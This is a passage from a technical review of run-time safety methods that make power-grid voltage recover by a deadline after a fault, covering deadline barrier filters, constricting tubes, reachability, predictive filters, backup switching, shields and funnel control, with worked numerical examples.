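ae^α + be^β, with α < 1 < β.

*From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (Bingöl, 2026) gives the resulting bound on the return time as 1/(a(1−α)) + 1/(b(β−1)), which holds from any starting point. The bound can be loose. With α = ½, β = 3/2 and a = b = 6.3, it is 0.64 seconds, while the true worst case is 0.5 seconds.

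Guaranteeing recovery by the deadline from every possible starting state makes the filter correct small violations more aggressively than necessary. With those constants, when the voltage is 0.15 p.u. too low, the filter requires it to rise at 2.8 p.u. per second, fourteen times the rate the actuators can achieve. If they could respond as required, the voltage would return to the safe range in 0.12 seconds.

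A controller with limited actuators cannot guarantee a return to safety by a deadline from arbitrarily far away, as *Fixed-time Control under Spatiotemporal and Input Constraints* (2019) acknowledges. Its quadratic program includes a slack term that keeps it solvable, but when the slack is positive, recovery may take longer than the time the user set. *Multi-rate Control Design under Input Constraints via Fixed-Time Barrier Functions* (2021) defines the set of states from which the system can return to safety within a fixed time. According to the review *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023), the region from which recovery works grows with stronger actuators or a later deadline.

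### Gains that grow towards the deadline

Prescribed-time methods put the clock into the controller. The simplest version divides the remaining shortfall by the remaining time:

dV/dt = e/(T − t).

The gain, 1/(T − t), becomes infinite at the deadline, but the action itself can stay finite. Abdel Aal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Prescribed-Time Regulation*, point out that under this rule the shortfall shrinks in proportion to the time remaining, so the ratio of the two stays constant. In the voltage example, that ratio is 0.3 p.u. per second.

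That holds only while the system can change as fast as the rule requires. If the voltage can rise by only 0.2 p.u. per second, the rule requires 0.7 p.u. per second with a tenth of a second left and 5.2 p.u. per second with a hundredth left. The effect of measurement errors also grows as the deadline approaches. With a hundredth of a second left, the gain is 100 per second, so a voltmeter error of 0.005 p.u. changes the commanded rate by 0.5 p.u. per second.

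Engineers often stop the gain from growing shortly before the deadline. Abdel Aal and colleagues showed that if a system's speed is at most L(t) times its distance from the target, it can reach the target exactly by the deadline only if the integral of L up to the deadline is infinite. If the integral is a finite value B, at least a fraction e^(−B) of the initial distance remains. In the voltage example, freezing the gain at 20 per second gives B = 3.3, which leaves 3.7% of the shortfall and a voltage of 0.894 p.u. This limit does not apply to finite-time methods, because their speed near the target is not proportional to the distance.

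The theorem applies to reaching a single point, whereas a voltage only has to get above a floor. With the same frozen gain, a controller that aims for 0.91 p.u. reaches 0.904 p.u. by the deadline if the actuators can deliver the required 0.32 p.u. per second. Recovery therefore doesn't require infinite gain here, but it still depends on actuator strength. In the simulations with saturating actuators in *Semi-global exact prescribed-time stabilization of linear systems by bounded linear time-varying feedback* (2026), the chosen recovery time had to increase as the set of possible starting states grew.

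### A tube that closes on the target

In *Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control*, Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026) reduce recovery to keeping the state inside a set, a problem that barrier functions already solve. They enlarge the target set until it contains the current state, then shrink it back to its original size by the deadline, keeping the state inside throughout.

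The enlargement equals the initial violation, r₀ = −h(x(0)), or zero if the system starts safe. A schedule r(t) starts at r₀, never increases, and reaches zero at the deadline T. The tube at time t is the set of states where

h(x) + r(t) ≥ 0.

At the start the left-hand side is exactly zero, so the state sits on the edge of the tube. The filter then applies the usual barrier condition to h + r:

dh/dt + dr/dt ≥ −γ(h + r),

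where γ is zero at zero and increases from there. If the condition holds throughout, the state never leaves the tube. At time T the tube is the target set itself, so the state must be in it. From then on r is zero, and the ordinary barrier condition keeps the system there.

Lindemann and Dimarogonas's allowances work the same way. The difference is that Gadginmath and colleagues set the allowance from the violation that actually occurred and calculate whether the actuators can keep up with it. On the edge of the tube, the condition requires h to rise at least as fast as r falls. Let σ(x) be the fastest rate at which any permitted action can raise h in state x. The quadratic program has a solution on the edge only if r falls no faster than σ(x). A linear schedule falls at the constant rate r₀/T, so it is feasible everywhere in the tube if

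T ≥ T_min = r₀/σ_min,

where σ_min is the lowest value of σ anywhere in the tube.

For the voltage that starts at 0.75 p.u. and can rise by 0.2 p.u. per second, each deadline has its own minimum:

| Required level | Deadline | r₀ (p.u.) | T_min | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 p.u. | 0.33 s | 0.05 | 0.25 s | Yes |
| 0.90 p.u. | 0.5 s | 0.15 | 0.75 s | No |
| 0.95 p.u. | 1.5 s | 0.20 | 1.0 s | Yes |

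The second line agrees with the earlier viability calculation. The formula shows the failure as soon as the fault clears, so a designer can specify a fallback, such as applying full effort and recovering a quarter of a second late.

The result depends on knowing σ_min. If stalled motors limit the voltage rise to 0.05 p.u. per second, T_min for the second line is three seconds. If they pull the voltage down faster than load shedding can raise it, σ_min is negative and no deadline satisfies the condition.

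Overestimating authority can also produce a recovery that doesn't last. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) compares three controllers on a simulated system that starts outside the safe set, at h = −1.35. The controller given the system's parameters recovered in 0.64 seconds, and one that estimated them and added a safety margin recovered in 0.53. Both stayed in the safe set. The third, which had no margin, entered the safe set after 0.71 seconds but left it again, and h was −5.3 after five seconds.

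### How tight is the minimum recovery time?

Gadginmath and colleagues tested the formula on a car that follows another too closely. The car travels at 24 m/s, 30 metres behind one travelling at 20 m/s, and should keep 1.8 seconds behind it. At 24 m/s that takes 43.2 metres, so r₀ = 13.2. Comfort limits the brakes to about a quarter of gravity. At the start the car is closing the gap by 4 metres every second, which offsets most of the benefit of braking, so σ_min is only about 0.70 metres per second. The formula gives

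T_min = 13.2/0.70 = 18.79 seconds

(with σ_min unrounded). In a simulation with a deadline of 19.73 seconds, 5% above the minimum, the car followed the edge of the tube and recovered on time. When the researchers varied the deadline, the program became unsolvable at exactly 18.79 seconds.

Under the paper's equations, full braking from the start restores the required distance in only about three seconds, because a slower car needs less room and soon stops closing the gap. Bingöl distinguishes the shortest time the physical system can achieve, the shortest time a given family of controllers can achieve, and the time a proof certifies. The 18.79 seconds is the minimum for controllers with a linear schedule. Such a schedule requires the same rate of progress throughout, even at the start, when the car can make the least. Once the two cars' speeds match, σ is about 4.6, more than six times its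 starting value. A schedule that required slower progress at first and faster progress later could therefore meet a much earlier deadline.

In the simple voltage model, σ is constant, so no schedule can restore safety faster than the linear one, and 0.75 seconds is the physical minimum. In a real grid, control authority changes as motors stall or restart, so a deadline shorter than the formula's minimum may still be achievable.

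A polynomial schedule, r₀(1 − t/T)^p, demands the most effort at the start for any p above 1, although Gadginmath and colleagues write that it defers effort towards the deadline. With p = 2, which they use in two of their examples, the demand starts at twice the average and falls to zero. The car example would need an even later deadline under such a schedule, because the car's control authority is lowest at the start.

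### Six robots and one constraint

The tube adds only one constraint to the quadratic program, however many state variables there are, which is its main advantage over exact reachability methods. Gadginmath and colleagues demonstrated this on six wheeled robots, each with two position coordinates and a heading, for a total of 18 state variables. An exact method that used a grid with 100 points per variable would need 10³⁶ points. The robots had to reach the corners of a hexagon within 17 or 20 seconds. Keeping them at least 0.55 metres apart added 15 constraints, one for each pair.

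The nominal controller was deliberately slow, so the robots depended on the filter to meet the deadline. All six entered their target circles, 0.4 metres in radius, on time whether the deadline was 17 or 20 seconds. The filter intervened more with the 17-second deadline. When a standard barrier condition replaced the tube, the robots had not arrived after 20 seconds.

The proven guarantee is weaker than the simulation results. The function h adds up the squared errors of all six robots, so it can be nonnegative while one robot is almost a metre from its target and the other five are on theirs. With a similar sum over grid buses, small errors at some buses could offset a large error at a bus that had failed to recover. For voltage, h has to be the lowest bus voltage minus the floor, as before, or each bus needs its own tube. The feasibility theorem covers the tube and the actuator limits,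 but not possible conflicts with the collision constraints.

A further test shows why a margin at the deadline is useful. A point mass controlled through its acceleration had to come within 0.5 metres of the origin in 25 seconds. The researchers let the tube shrink slightly beyond the target, so that h should have been at least 0.125 at the deadline. In simulation h reached only 0.121, and without the margin the same error would have made the mass miss the deadline.

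### Following a chosen recovery curve

A tube sets a lower limit on progress, so the system may recover sooner. *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking* makes the system follow a set path instead. The designer picks a curve that rises from the initial violation to zero at the deadline, and the filter enforces the barrier condition as an equality instead of an inequality. Since the system starts on the curve, it stays there and reaches the boundary exactly at the deadline. An optimiser can pick the curve that uses the least energy, or the one that ends with the car closest to its desired speed.

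In a car-following test with a 15-second deadline, the new method used about 25% less control effort than a finite-time condition and about 65% less than a fixed-time one. Those two conditions returned the car to safety before the deadline, which required extra braking. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because the optimiser chose its curve to minimise control effort.

The larger test was a simulated roundabout with three entries. Automated cars there can violate the merging distance as they pass from one section to the next, and they have to restore it before the conflicting car reaches the merging point. The researchers counted the time steps, per car, in which no conflict-free merging order existed:

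| Recovery method | Balanced traffic | Unbalanced traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier only | 0.536 | 1.255 | 0.725 |
| Fixed-time | 0.518 | 1.000 | 0.450 |
| Finite-time | 0.232 | 0.418 | 0.213 |
| Exact-time | 0.161 | 0.309 | 0.213 |

The finite-time method achieves most of the improvement over the standard barrier, and the exact-time method adds no further improvement in heavy traffic. The exact-time method used 3 to 6% less energy than the finite-time method, with almost no change in travel time.

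The roundabout program also contains a slack variable, and the car recovers at exactly the chosen time only when the slack is zero. Positive slack makes the car recover faster than the curve requires, so the chosen time becomes an upper limit. Slack doesn't help if the brakes are too weak for the car to follow the curve. The filter predicts the deadline from the other car's current motion, so if that car speeds up, it reaches the merging point before the recovery is due to finish.

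Returning to safety exactly at the deadline makes sense when early recovery wastes energy and a small delay does little harm. After a grid fault, this would slightly reduce load shedding, but the voltage would reach 0.90 p.u. only at the last permitted instant, leaving no margin for a slow switch.

### A timer that counts the violation

All of these methods need a start time and a deadline for each recovery. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Timed Recovery Safe Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, replace them with a timer η that runs only while the system is in violation. The permitted violation at any moment is

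γ(τ − η),

where τ is the longest permitted excursion and γ is a positive constant. The limit shrinks as the timer runs and reaches zero when η = τ. A barrier condition on the state and the timer together enforces it. An excursion therefore can't last longer than τ, because by then the permitted violation would be zero.

For the 0.90 p.u. floor, with τ = 0.5 seconds and γ = 0.2, the rule at first permits a shortfall of 0.10 p.u. and then requires the voltage to stay above 0.80 + 0.2η. This is the ramp from the previous section, except that it now starts when the violation begins.

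When the violation ends, the timer η decays gradually instead of jumping to zero. Suppose the voltage spends 0.3 seconds below the floor, then 0.2 seconds above it, and the timer decays exponentially at a rate of 5 per second. The timer falls to 0.11 seconds, so a second dip may last 0.39 seconds instead of 0.5. This partial reset is one possible way to handle second faults.

Luo and colleagues, however, designed the rule for an optimisation algorithm rather than a machine. The algorithm moves downhill on a cost function, subject to constraints. Letting it break them briefly is useful when the permitted region is in separate pieces, as it can be in power-flow problems, because the algorithm can cross a forbidden gap to reach a better solution. The filter's corrections to the algorithm's motion have no size limit, so the proof that a correction always exists can multiply a helpful direction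 by as large a number as necessary. A substation can't make arbitrarily large corrections. The proof also assumes that the violation starts within the permitted amount, whereas a second short circuit can immediately push the voltage far below the permitted level.

The guarantee is also weaker than the recovery criterion. It is a form of recurrence, in which a system may leave a set as long as it returns within a fixed time. *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) developed the idea for control systems. Recurrence lets the voltage drop again later, so an ordinary barrier would have to take over after the first return.

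### Whether a solution will exist later

A filter is recursively feasible if a solution to its quadratic program at one step guarantees a solution at every later step, provided the filter applies the actions it finds. Solving the program at the current step doesn't guarantee this, because an action that satisfies the current constraints can lead to a state where the program has no solution.

One approach adds a constraint that keeps the system away from such states. *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) proves that this works if the added constraint never conflicts with the original ones. If it does conflict with them, the designer needs another constraint to prevent this, and possibly more after that, with no guarantee that the process ends.

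Gadginmath and colleagues leave recursive feasibility open. Their theorem seems to provide it in the simplest case, when σ_min is the lowest authority anywhere in the tube, because every state in the tube then has a solution and the filter keeps the system in the tube. But designers can rarely search the whole tube. In the car example, they calculated σ_min for speeds between 20 and 24 m/s. At 25 m/s, σ would be about −0.28, so even full braking would not stop h from falling. A learned controller that opened up some distance and then accelerated past 24 m/s would take the car outside the range for which they calculated the minimum time.

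Learned controllers can make the problem worse by using slack to delay recovery. A conventional recovery controller pushes towards the target, so it usually runs ahead of the tube. A network trained with a penalty on load shedding may learn to wait, and if the filter was active during training, the network was never exposed to the consequences of waiting too long. If it does wait, the filter makes only the smallest correction needed at each step, and the voltage follows the edge of the tube to the deadline.

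Suppose the voltage starts at 0.85 p.u., can rise by 0.2 p.u. per second, and must reach 0.90 in half a second. It needs only a quarter of a second at full effort, so half the time is slack. At 0.3 seconds more motors stall, and the maximum rate falls to 0.05 p.u. per second. The result depends on how the controller used the first 0.3 seconds:

| Behaviour before the change | Voltage at 0.3 s | Best possible voltage at 0.5 s |
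|---|---|---|
| Full effort until 0.90 p.u. | 0.900 | At least 0.900 |
| Edge of a quadratic tube (p = 2) | 0.892 | 0.902 |
| Edge of a linear tube | 0.880 | 0.890 |

The linear tube satisfied its feasibility condition from the time the fault cleared until the change, but the voltage still missed the deadline. With the quadratic tube, the voltage met the deadline because the tube required most of the progress early, while control authority was still available. However, the quadratic tube sheds load sooner and overrides the network more, including in the many recoveries where nothing goes wrong.

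van Wijk, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering for Liveness*, protect the slack differently. Their filter has a backup controller that can return the system to the required set in a known time T_b. If the system may stay outside for at most T, the main controller acts until T − T_b has passed, and then the backup takes over. Until then, a barrier condition blocks any action that would put the backup's return out of reach. They tested this on a simulated racing drone that had to see a navigation beacon at least every 6 seconds and whose backup needed 2.2. The drone could therefore fly for 3.8 seconds without a beacon before the backup stepped in. That happened twice, and the drone still passed both gates.

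The main controller can't use up the time the backup needs, so the guarantee holds as long as T_b is right, but it can use all the remaining time. In the voltage example, T_b would be 0.25 seconds, and a network could keep the voltage flat for that long before the backup acted. The voltage would be only 0.86 p.u. when the motors stalled at 0.3 seconds and would end at 0.87, lower than with either tube. For a grid, the designer would have to base T_b on the worst stalling that could still happen, not on the authority available when the fault clears.

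## What other run-time safeguards can handle a deadline?

A barrier filter reacts to the bound's current slope, so the designer has to turn each deadline into a ramp beforehand. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, predictive filters and backup controllers can use the deadline directly. Funnel control also needs a curve but requires much less knowledge of the system.

### Working backwards from the deadline

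Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the viable set, the states that can still meet every present and future floor. It gives each state x and time t a value W(x,t), which is the lowest margin h the system will have between t and the end of the horizon T if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible. A state is viable if W is zero or positive.

A bus at 0.82 p.u. just after clearance, whose voltage can rise by at most 0.2 p.u. per second, has a present margin of 0.12. Its margin will be tightest at the half-second deadline, when the floor is 0.90 and the voltage can be at most 0.92, so W is 0.02. If the bus were at 0.75 p.u. instead, its present margin would still be positive, at 0.05, but W would be −0.05.

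Derajić gives the equation for W when the bound changes with time:

min{ ∂W/∂t + H(x, ∇W), h(x,t) − W(x,t) } = 0, with W(x,T) = h(x,T).

H is the fastest rate at which the controller can raise W against the worst disturbance. At every point, one of the two terms in the brackets is zero. If the second is zero, the margin is smallest now, and W equals the present margin. If the first is zero, the margin will be smallest later, and W stays constant as long as the controller and the disturbance both act optimally.

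A solver starts at T and works backwards. For each time step Δ, it adds Δ·H to the stored values, then caps each value at the margin for that moment. In the voltage model, W at 0.5 seconds is V − 0.90. Stepping back 0.1 seconds adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which gives V − 0.88. The margin at 0.4 seconds is larger, at V − 0.80, so the value stays at V − 0.88. The lowest viable voltage at 0.4 seconds is therefore 0.88 p.u., as in the earlier table.

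The result guarantees nothing after T. For voltage recovery this is easy to fix, because the floor stops changing at 1.5 seconds. The designer can first compute the states from which voltage can be kept above 0.95 p.u. indefinitely, then start the backward calculation from those.

The simplest filter built on W passes the network's actions unchanged while W is above a small threshold, and otherwise applies the action that raises W fastest. If the network does nothing at 0.82 p.u., W falls from 0.02 to zero in 0.1 seconds. Full effort from then on brings the voltage to exactly 0.90 at the deadline. A filter that updates every 0.02 seconds has to step in by W = 0.004, because W can fall by that much between updates. A quadratic program that uses W as its barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently. In the voltage model, W is the height above the ramp, so the quadratic program gives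 the same filter as before, but the designer doesn't have to find the ramp by hand.

### What learning gains and loses

The computation needed for the exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Derajić puts the practical limit at roughly five or six. The 39-bus grid has ten generators, each with an angle and a speed, so using 100 points per variable would require 10⁴⁰ points, not counting any variables for motors.

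A neural network can approximate W without a grid. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) train one over a series of time windows, starting with the final window and working backwards. Once the network for a window is accurate enough, they freeze it and use it as the end condition for the window before. To find the best action in a state, they try each actuator at its upper and lower limits and compare the values of the resulting states. Time is an input to the network, so the method could in principle handle a moving floor, although their safety constraints were fixed.

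Tests of the method covered systems with up to 80 state variables. For a 13-variable quadrotor that had to fly through a gate, the network labelled 3.73% of the state space as safe. A statistical check then certified 3.65% of the state space, while two competing methods had no certifiable region. The percentages are low mainly because most random starting states lead to a violation whatever the controller does. But the certificate only establishes, with very high confidence, that at most 1% of the states in the region lead to a violation. An exact solution would rule out violations from every state in the region, under the assumed model.

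Derajić limits the damage from such errors by having the network learn only the difference between the present margin and W. This difference is never negative, so even a network that has learned poorly can't label a state that already violates the bound as safe. It can still be wrong about future violations. For example, at 0.75 p.u. just after clearance, the correct difference is 0.10, and a network that outputs 0.04 would wrongly call the state viable.

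Safety filters are harder to learn for longer horizons. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, trained a filter for a racing car that runs in about 3 milliseconds. With the same training budget, its failure rate was 35% for a 4.5-second horizon and 47% for a 6-second horizon. Adding training examples from paths that only just stay safe cut these rates to 16% and 36%, and longer training reduced the rate to 8% in another test. The voltage criterion needs a horizon of only 1.5 seconds, but it applies to a system with many more variables.

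The best evidence from hardware also comes from a car. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) uses the tyres' grip as an input to its network, so one network covers many road surfaces. At each step the filter checks 129 candidate actions and applies the acceptable one closest to the driver's command. When a professional driver tried to leave the track in a full-size car, the filter kept the car's centre of gravity within the track in every session.

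In simulation, there were no violations when the filter had the correct grip value. When the true value was 0.92 and the filter's estimate was off by 0.20, the car left the track in 43% of runs if the filter assumed too much grip and 40% if it assumed too little. The hardware tests covered errors of up to 0.12. Underestimating grip can cause failures because steering commands that suit a slippery road can be wrong for a dry one. Similarly, a grid filter that always assumed the worst motor stalling could shed so much load that the voltage overshot.

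Sahin and colleagues call their network uncertified. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proves that its learned filters are safe, but only on four small benchmarks with three to six network inputs and fixed constraints.

### Planning past the last deadline

A predictive safety filter doesn't store a value for every state. It looks for one safe plan from the present state, starting with an action as close as possible to the network's proposal. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, presented the method for fixed constraints. For a moving bound, each predicted state has to satisfy the bound at its own time:

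```
minimise    |u₀ − u_net|²
subject to  x₀ = the measured state
            xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), with uᵢ within the actuators' limits
            xᵢ in C(t + iΔ), for i = 0, …, N − 1
            x_N in the terminal set
```

The filter applies only the first action, u₀, and solves the problem again at the next step. The system must be able to stay safely in the terminal set, because the plan does not cover what happens after its last step.

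Suppose the voltage is 0.82 p.u. at clearance, the steps are 0.1 seconds long and the network always proposes to wait. A filter that plans 1.5 seconds ahead lets the network wait for one step, because four steps of full effort still bring the voltage to 0.90 by the deadline. The filter then overrides the network 0.1 seconds after clearance.

With a 0.3-second horizon and no terminal set, the half-second deadline doesn't fall within the horizon until 0.2 seconds. By then the voltage needs to rise by 0.08 p.u. and can rise by only 0.06, so the problem has no solution. Requiring each plan to end at 0.95 p.u. or above doesn't help. No 0.3-second plan gets from 0.82 to 0.95, so the filter would reject a state from which the voltage can meet every deadline.

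The horizon therefore has to extend past 1.5 seconds, when the floor tightens for the last time. From then on, a single terminal set works for every plan. A shorter horizon works only if the terminal set already accounts for the later floors, for example by requiring 0.86 p.u. at 0.3 seconds. Such a terminal set is a slice of the viable set, so the designer would still have to compute the viable set.

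The terminal set also ensures that the problem still has a solution at the next step. Suppose the filter has found a plan u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} and applied u₀. If the model was right, the system is now at the plan's second state. The remaining actions u₁, …, u_{N−1} are still safe, because the floor at each clock time hasn't changed. They lead the system into the terminal set, where some action keeps it inside. Adding that action gives a new full-length plan, though the solver may find a better one.

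Derajić points out that this argument fails when the terminal set changes from one step to the next, unless each set is compatible with the one after. The problem doesn't arise if the schedule has stopped changing. It does arise after a second fault, which changes both the state and the recovery clock and makes the old plan useless. It also arises each time the filter updates its forecasts of other vehicles.

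If the solver finds no new plan, the 2018 method falls back on the last successful one. It solves the problem again with a shorter horizon that ends when the old plan would have, then switches to a controller designed for the terminal set.

That doesn't help when there has never been a plan, as with a voltage of 0.75 p.u. at clearance. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) handle this case by first computing the smallest violations any plan can achieve, then allowing exactly those. In the voltage model, the filter would apply full effort and reach 0.90 p.u. a quarter of a second late. They prove that the system approaches the states from which the original problem has a solution, but they don't bound how long this takes, and they assume fixed constraints.

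Finding a terminal set is often the hardest part. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* notes that such sets are extremely hard to compute for nonlinear systems, and that replacing the terminal requirement with a penalty loses the guarantee. For a learned model, the feasibility proof in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) assumes both a terminal set that withstands disturbances and a limit on how uncertain the network's prediction is at the end of the plan. For a grid, the terminal set can't be defined by voltage alone, because a bus at 0.95 p.u. may sag again if nearby motors are close to stalling.

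### Switching to a backup in time

In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a simple, well-tested backup controller stands by while a more complex one runs the system. A monitor switches to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. If the complex controller is a neural network, the monitor's designer only needs to know how much harm the network can do between two checks.

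The switching rule is the one from van Wijk and colleagues' drone test, with two additions: the backup's longest recovery time T_b(x) now depends on the state x, and switching takes a further time δ. For a deadline D, the time to spare is

s = D − t − T_b(x) − δ,

and the latest safe moment to switch is when s reaches zero. Because T_b depends on the state, this moment moves as the network acts. If the network raises the voltage, it earns more time, and if the voltage falls, the switch has to come sooner.

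Suppose the voltage is 0.82 p.u. at clearance and the backup raises it by 0.2 p.u. per second after a delay of 0.05 seconds. Including the delay, the backup needs 0.45 seconds to reach 0.90 p.u., which leaves 0.05 seconds to spare before the deadline. If the monitor checks every 0.02 seconds, it has to determine whether switching at the next check would still be soon enough. If the network could lower the voltage by up to 0.1 p.u. per second, the voltage may drop by 0.002 p.u. between checks, which adds 0.01 seconds to the recovery. Together with the 0.02 seconds that pass, this can reduce the time to spare by 0.03 seconds, so the monitor has to switch whenever less than that remains. If the network holds the voltage flat, the monitor switches 0.04 seconds after clearance, and the voltage reaches 0.902 p.u. by the deadline.

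*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes switching designs that soon hand control back from latched ones, which keep the backup in charge until the system meets set criteria. Latching suits voltage recovery because a network that regained control as soon as the voltage passed 0.90 p.u. could let it drop again before the 0.95 p.u. deadline.

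A planned flight test combines several safeguards for a neural network that flies an aircraft into formation with a piloted one. A barrier filter prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a set area. A separate monitor switches off the experimental controls if the aircraft leaves a restricted part of its flight envelope. A human pilot on board can take over at any time. A grid controller could similarly have a filter around the neural network and conventional under-voltage relays as backup, but a human operator could not take over within half a second.

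The guarantee is only as reliable as the value used for T_b. Engineers can test a simple backup, such as one that sheds a fixed share of load at every substation, far more thoroughly than a neural network. But if worst-case motor stalling makes T_b longer than the deadline, the monitor has to switch to the backup immediately after every fault.

### Shields that veto single actions

An action shield checks each proposed action against a model and blocks the unsafe ones. It suits controllers that choose from a short list of actions, such as which line to disconnect. To build a strict shield, engineers work backwards through a finite model and mark every action after which a violation could become unavoidable. They can include a deadline by making the timer part of the model's state. For example, if each 0.1-second step of shedding raises the voltage by 0.02 p.u., a voltage of 0.82 p.u. with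 five steps left needs four steps of shedding, so the shield lets the controller wait once and then blocks waiting.

A cheaper version simulates only the next step. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, put such a shield around controllers that prevent power lines from overloading. The shield vetoes an action if the simulated grid would have a line above its thermal limit one step later. Malik then disconnected lines on a small 14-bus grid and ran each controller for up to 200 steps, with these averages over 20 runs:

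| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading (limit 1.0) | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Ordinary network with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The paper describes safety as an invariant that holds whatever the network does, but the second row contradicts that. The shield tripled survival, yet the average peak was still 14% above the limit. Vetoing an action can't help if every alternative also causes an overload, and looking one step ahead can't keep the grid from reaching that state. Malik writes in the main text that the shield replaces a vetoed action with the nearest safe one, but in the appendix that the replacement is to do nothing, which may be unsafe after a line outage.

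In the best run the shield hardly intervened, so the performance probably came mostly from the two-level controller. On a much larger grid, the ordinary network also survived all 200 steps without a shield. Its peak loading was 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full design, so that test provides little evidence about shielding.

The study concerns line loading, and its simulator calculates power flows, not the motor dynamics that delay voltage recovery. A one-step shield would also handle a deadline poorly. With steps of 0.1 seconds, it would first check the half-second floor at 0.4 seconds, when a voltage of 0.82 p.u. can reach only 0.84.

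### A funnel that needs almost no model

All the safeguards so far predict the effect of an action or rely on a tested recovery time. Funnel control, which Achim Ilchmann, Eugene Ryan and Christopher Sangwin introduced in 2002, does neither. The designer draws an envelope ψ(t) that narrows over time, and the controller pushes harder as the error e approaches its edge. A simple version for voltage, with e = 1.0 − V, is

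u = c·e/(ψ(t) − e),

where c is a positive constant. As e approaches ψ, the denominator approaches zero and the action grows without limit, which pushes the error back before it can cross.

The envelope ψ(t) = 0.20 − 0.2t corresponds to the ramp from 0.80 to 0.90 p.u. With c = 0.01 and a voltage of 0.82 p.u., the controller first raises the voltage by 0.09 p.u. per second. As the envelope tightens, the rate rises towards 0.2 p.u. per second but never exceeds it, and the voltage is about 0.905 p.u. at the deadline. The controller uses no model or predictions. The full method also limits overvoltage, using a second envelope on the other side of the target.

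Instead of a model, the proof relies on assumptions about the system's structure. In the basic version, the action must directly affect the error's rate of change, and the designer must know in which direction. Any hidden dynamics must stay bounded as long as the error does. The error must start inside the funnel, which may narrow but must never close completely.

The basic proof also assumes unlimited actuators. With limits, the designer has to show that the actuators can overcome the worst disturbance and still move the system fast enough to stay inside the funnel, which requires some of the knowledge the method was supposed to make unnecessary. If the voltage in the example could rise by only 0.15 p.u. per second, the controller would reach that limit after about 0.1 seconds and the voltage would leave the funnel at about 0.3 seconds. Outside the funnel, ψ − e is negative, so the formula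 would lower the voltage instead of raising it. A real controller needs an explicit rule for this case, such as applying full effort until the voltage is back inside.

To protect a learned controller, a designer can add a funnel controller's action to the network's and set the added action to zero while the error is small, for example below half the width of the funnel. The network then acts alone near the middle of the funnel. If the network's outputs have fixed limits, the designer can treat them in the proof as one more bounded disturbance. Unlike a quadratic program, the funnel controller doesn't compute the smallest sufficient correction.

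Funnel control suits electric drives and inverters better than it suits load shedding, because it needs an action it can adjust smoothly in both directions. Substations disconnect customers in blocks and can't reconnect them a few milliseconds later. Voltmeter errors are also a problem near the funnel's edge, because an error of 0.005 p.u. can make the calculated action infinite when the voltage is 0.005 p.u. from the edge.

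### How the safeguards compare

| Safeguard | What it must know | Work at each step | Scale | How it handles a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter | How actions affect the bound, and a barrier the actuators can keep up with | One small quadratic program | Large systems, if a designer can find the barrier | Through the slope of a ramp or tube |
| Hamilton-Jacobi filter | Full model, actuator limits and worst disturbances | Looking up W or running a network | Five or six variables exactly, up to 80 in tests of learned versions | Includes every future floor in W |
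| Predictive filter | Model that is accurate over the horizon, and a terminal set | Optimising a whole plan | Work grows with the horizon and the number of variables | Applies each floor at its own time |
| Backup switching | Upper limit on the backup's recovery time | Comparing that limit with the time left | Any system for which engineers can establish the limit | Switches while the backup still has enough time |
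| Action shield | What each action leads to | Checking actions by table or simulation | Short lists of actions | Only with a timer or enough lookahead |
| Funnel control | Direction of the action's effect, bounded hidden dynamics and sufficient actuators | One formula | One controlled quantity per actuator in the basic form | Narrows the envelope by the deadline |

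## Can the whole loop be verified before it is put to use?

Besides using run-time safeguards to correct a controller's actions, engineers can try to prove before deployment that the closed loop meets its bounds from every starting state and under every disturbance in a stated range. Simulation can't prove this, because it covers only the cases that someone has run. Current tools can prove that small systems with networks of up to about a thousand neurons meet requirements with deadlines, and the proof often takes only seconds. For power grids with a safety filter in the loop, the proofs so far cover small load changes and fixed limits, not recovery from a fault.

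### A network's outputs and the loop it drives

Much of the research on verifying neural networks concerns the network alone. The user specifies a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. A tool then tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the range, or to find an input that breaks it. For load shedding, the condition might be that the network disconnects at least 10% of a substation's load whenever the voltage there is below 0.85 p.u.

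This kind of checking has reached large networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly contest whose benchmarks include an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

But a proof of the 10% condition would not show that the voltage recovers. Whether 10% is enough depends on how many motors have stalled, and every action changes the voltages the network receives next. The proof could also fail because the network breaks the condition only in states the grid never reaches. Closed-loop verification therefore has to include the physics and track how the network and the system affect each other over many steps.

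### Forward reachability, step by step

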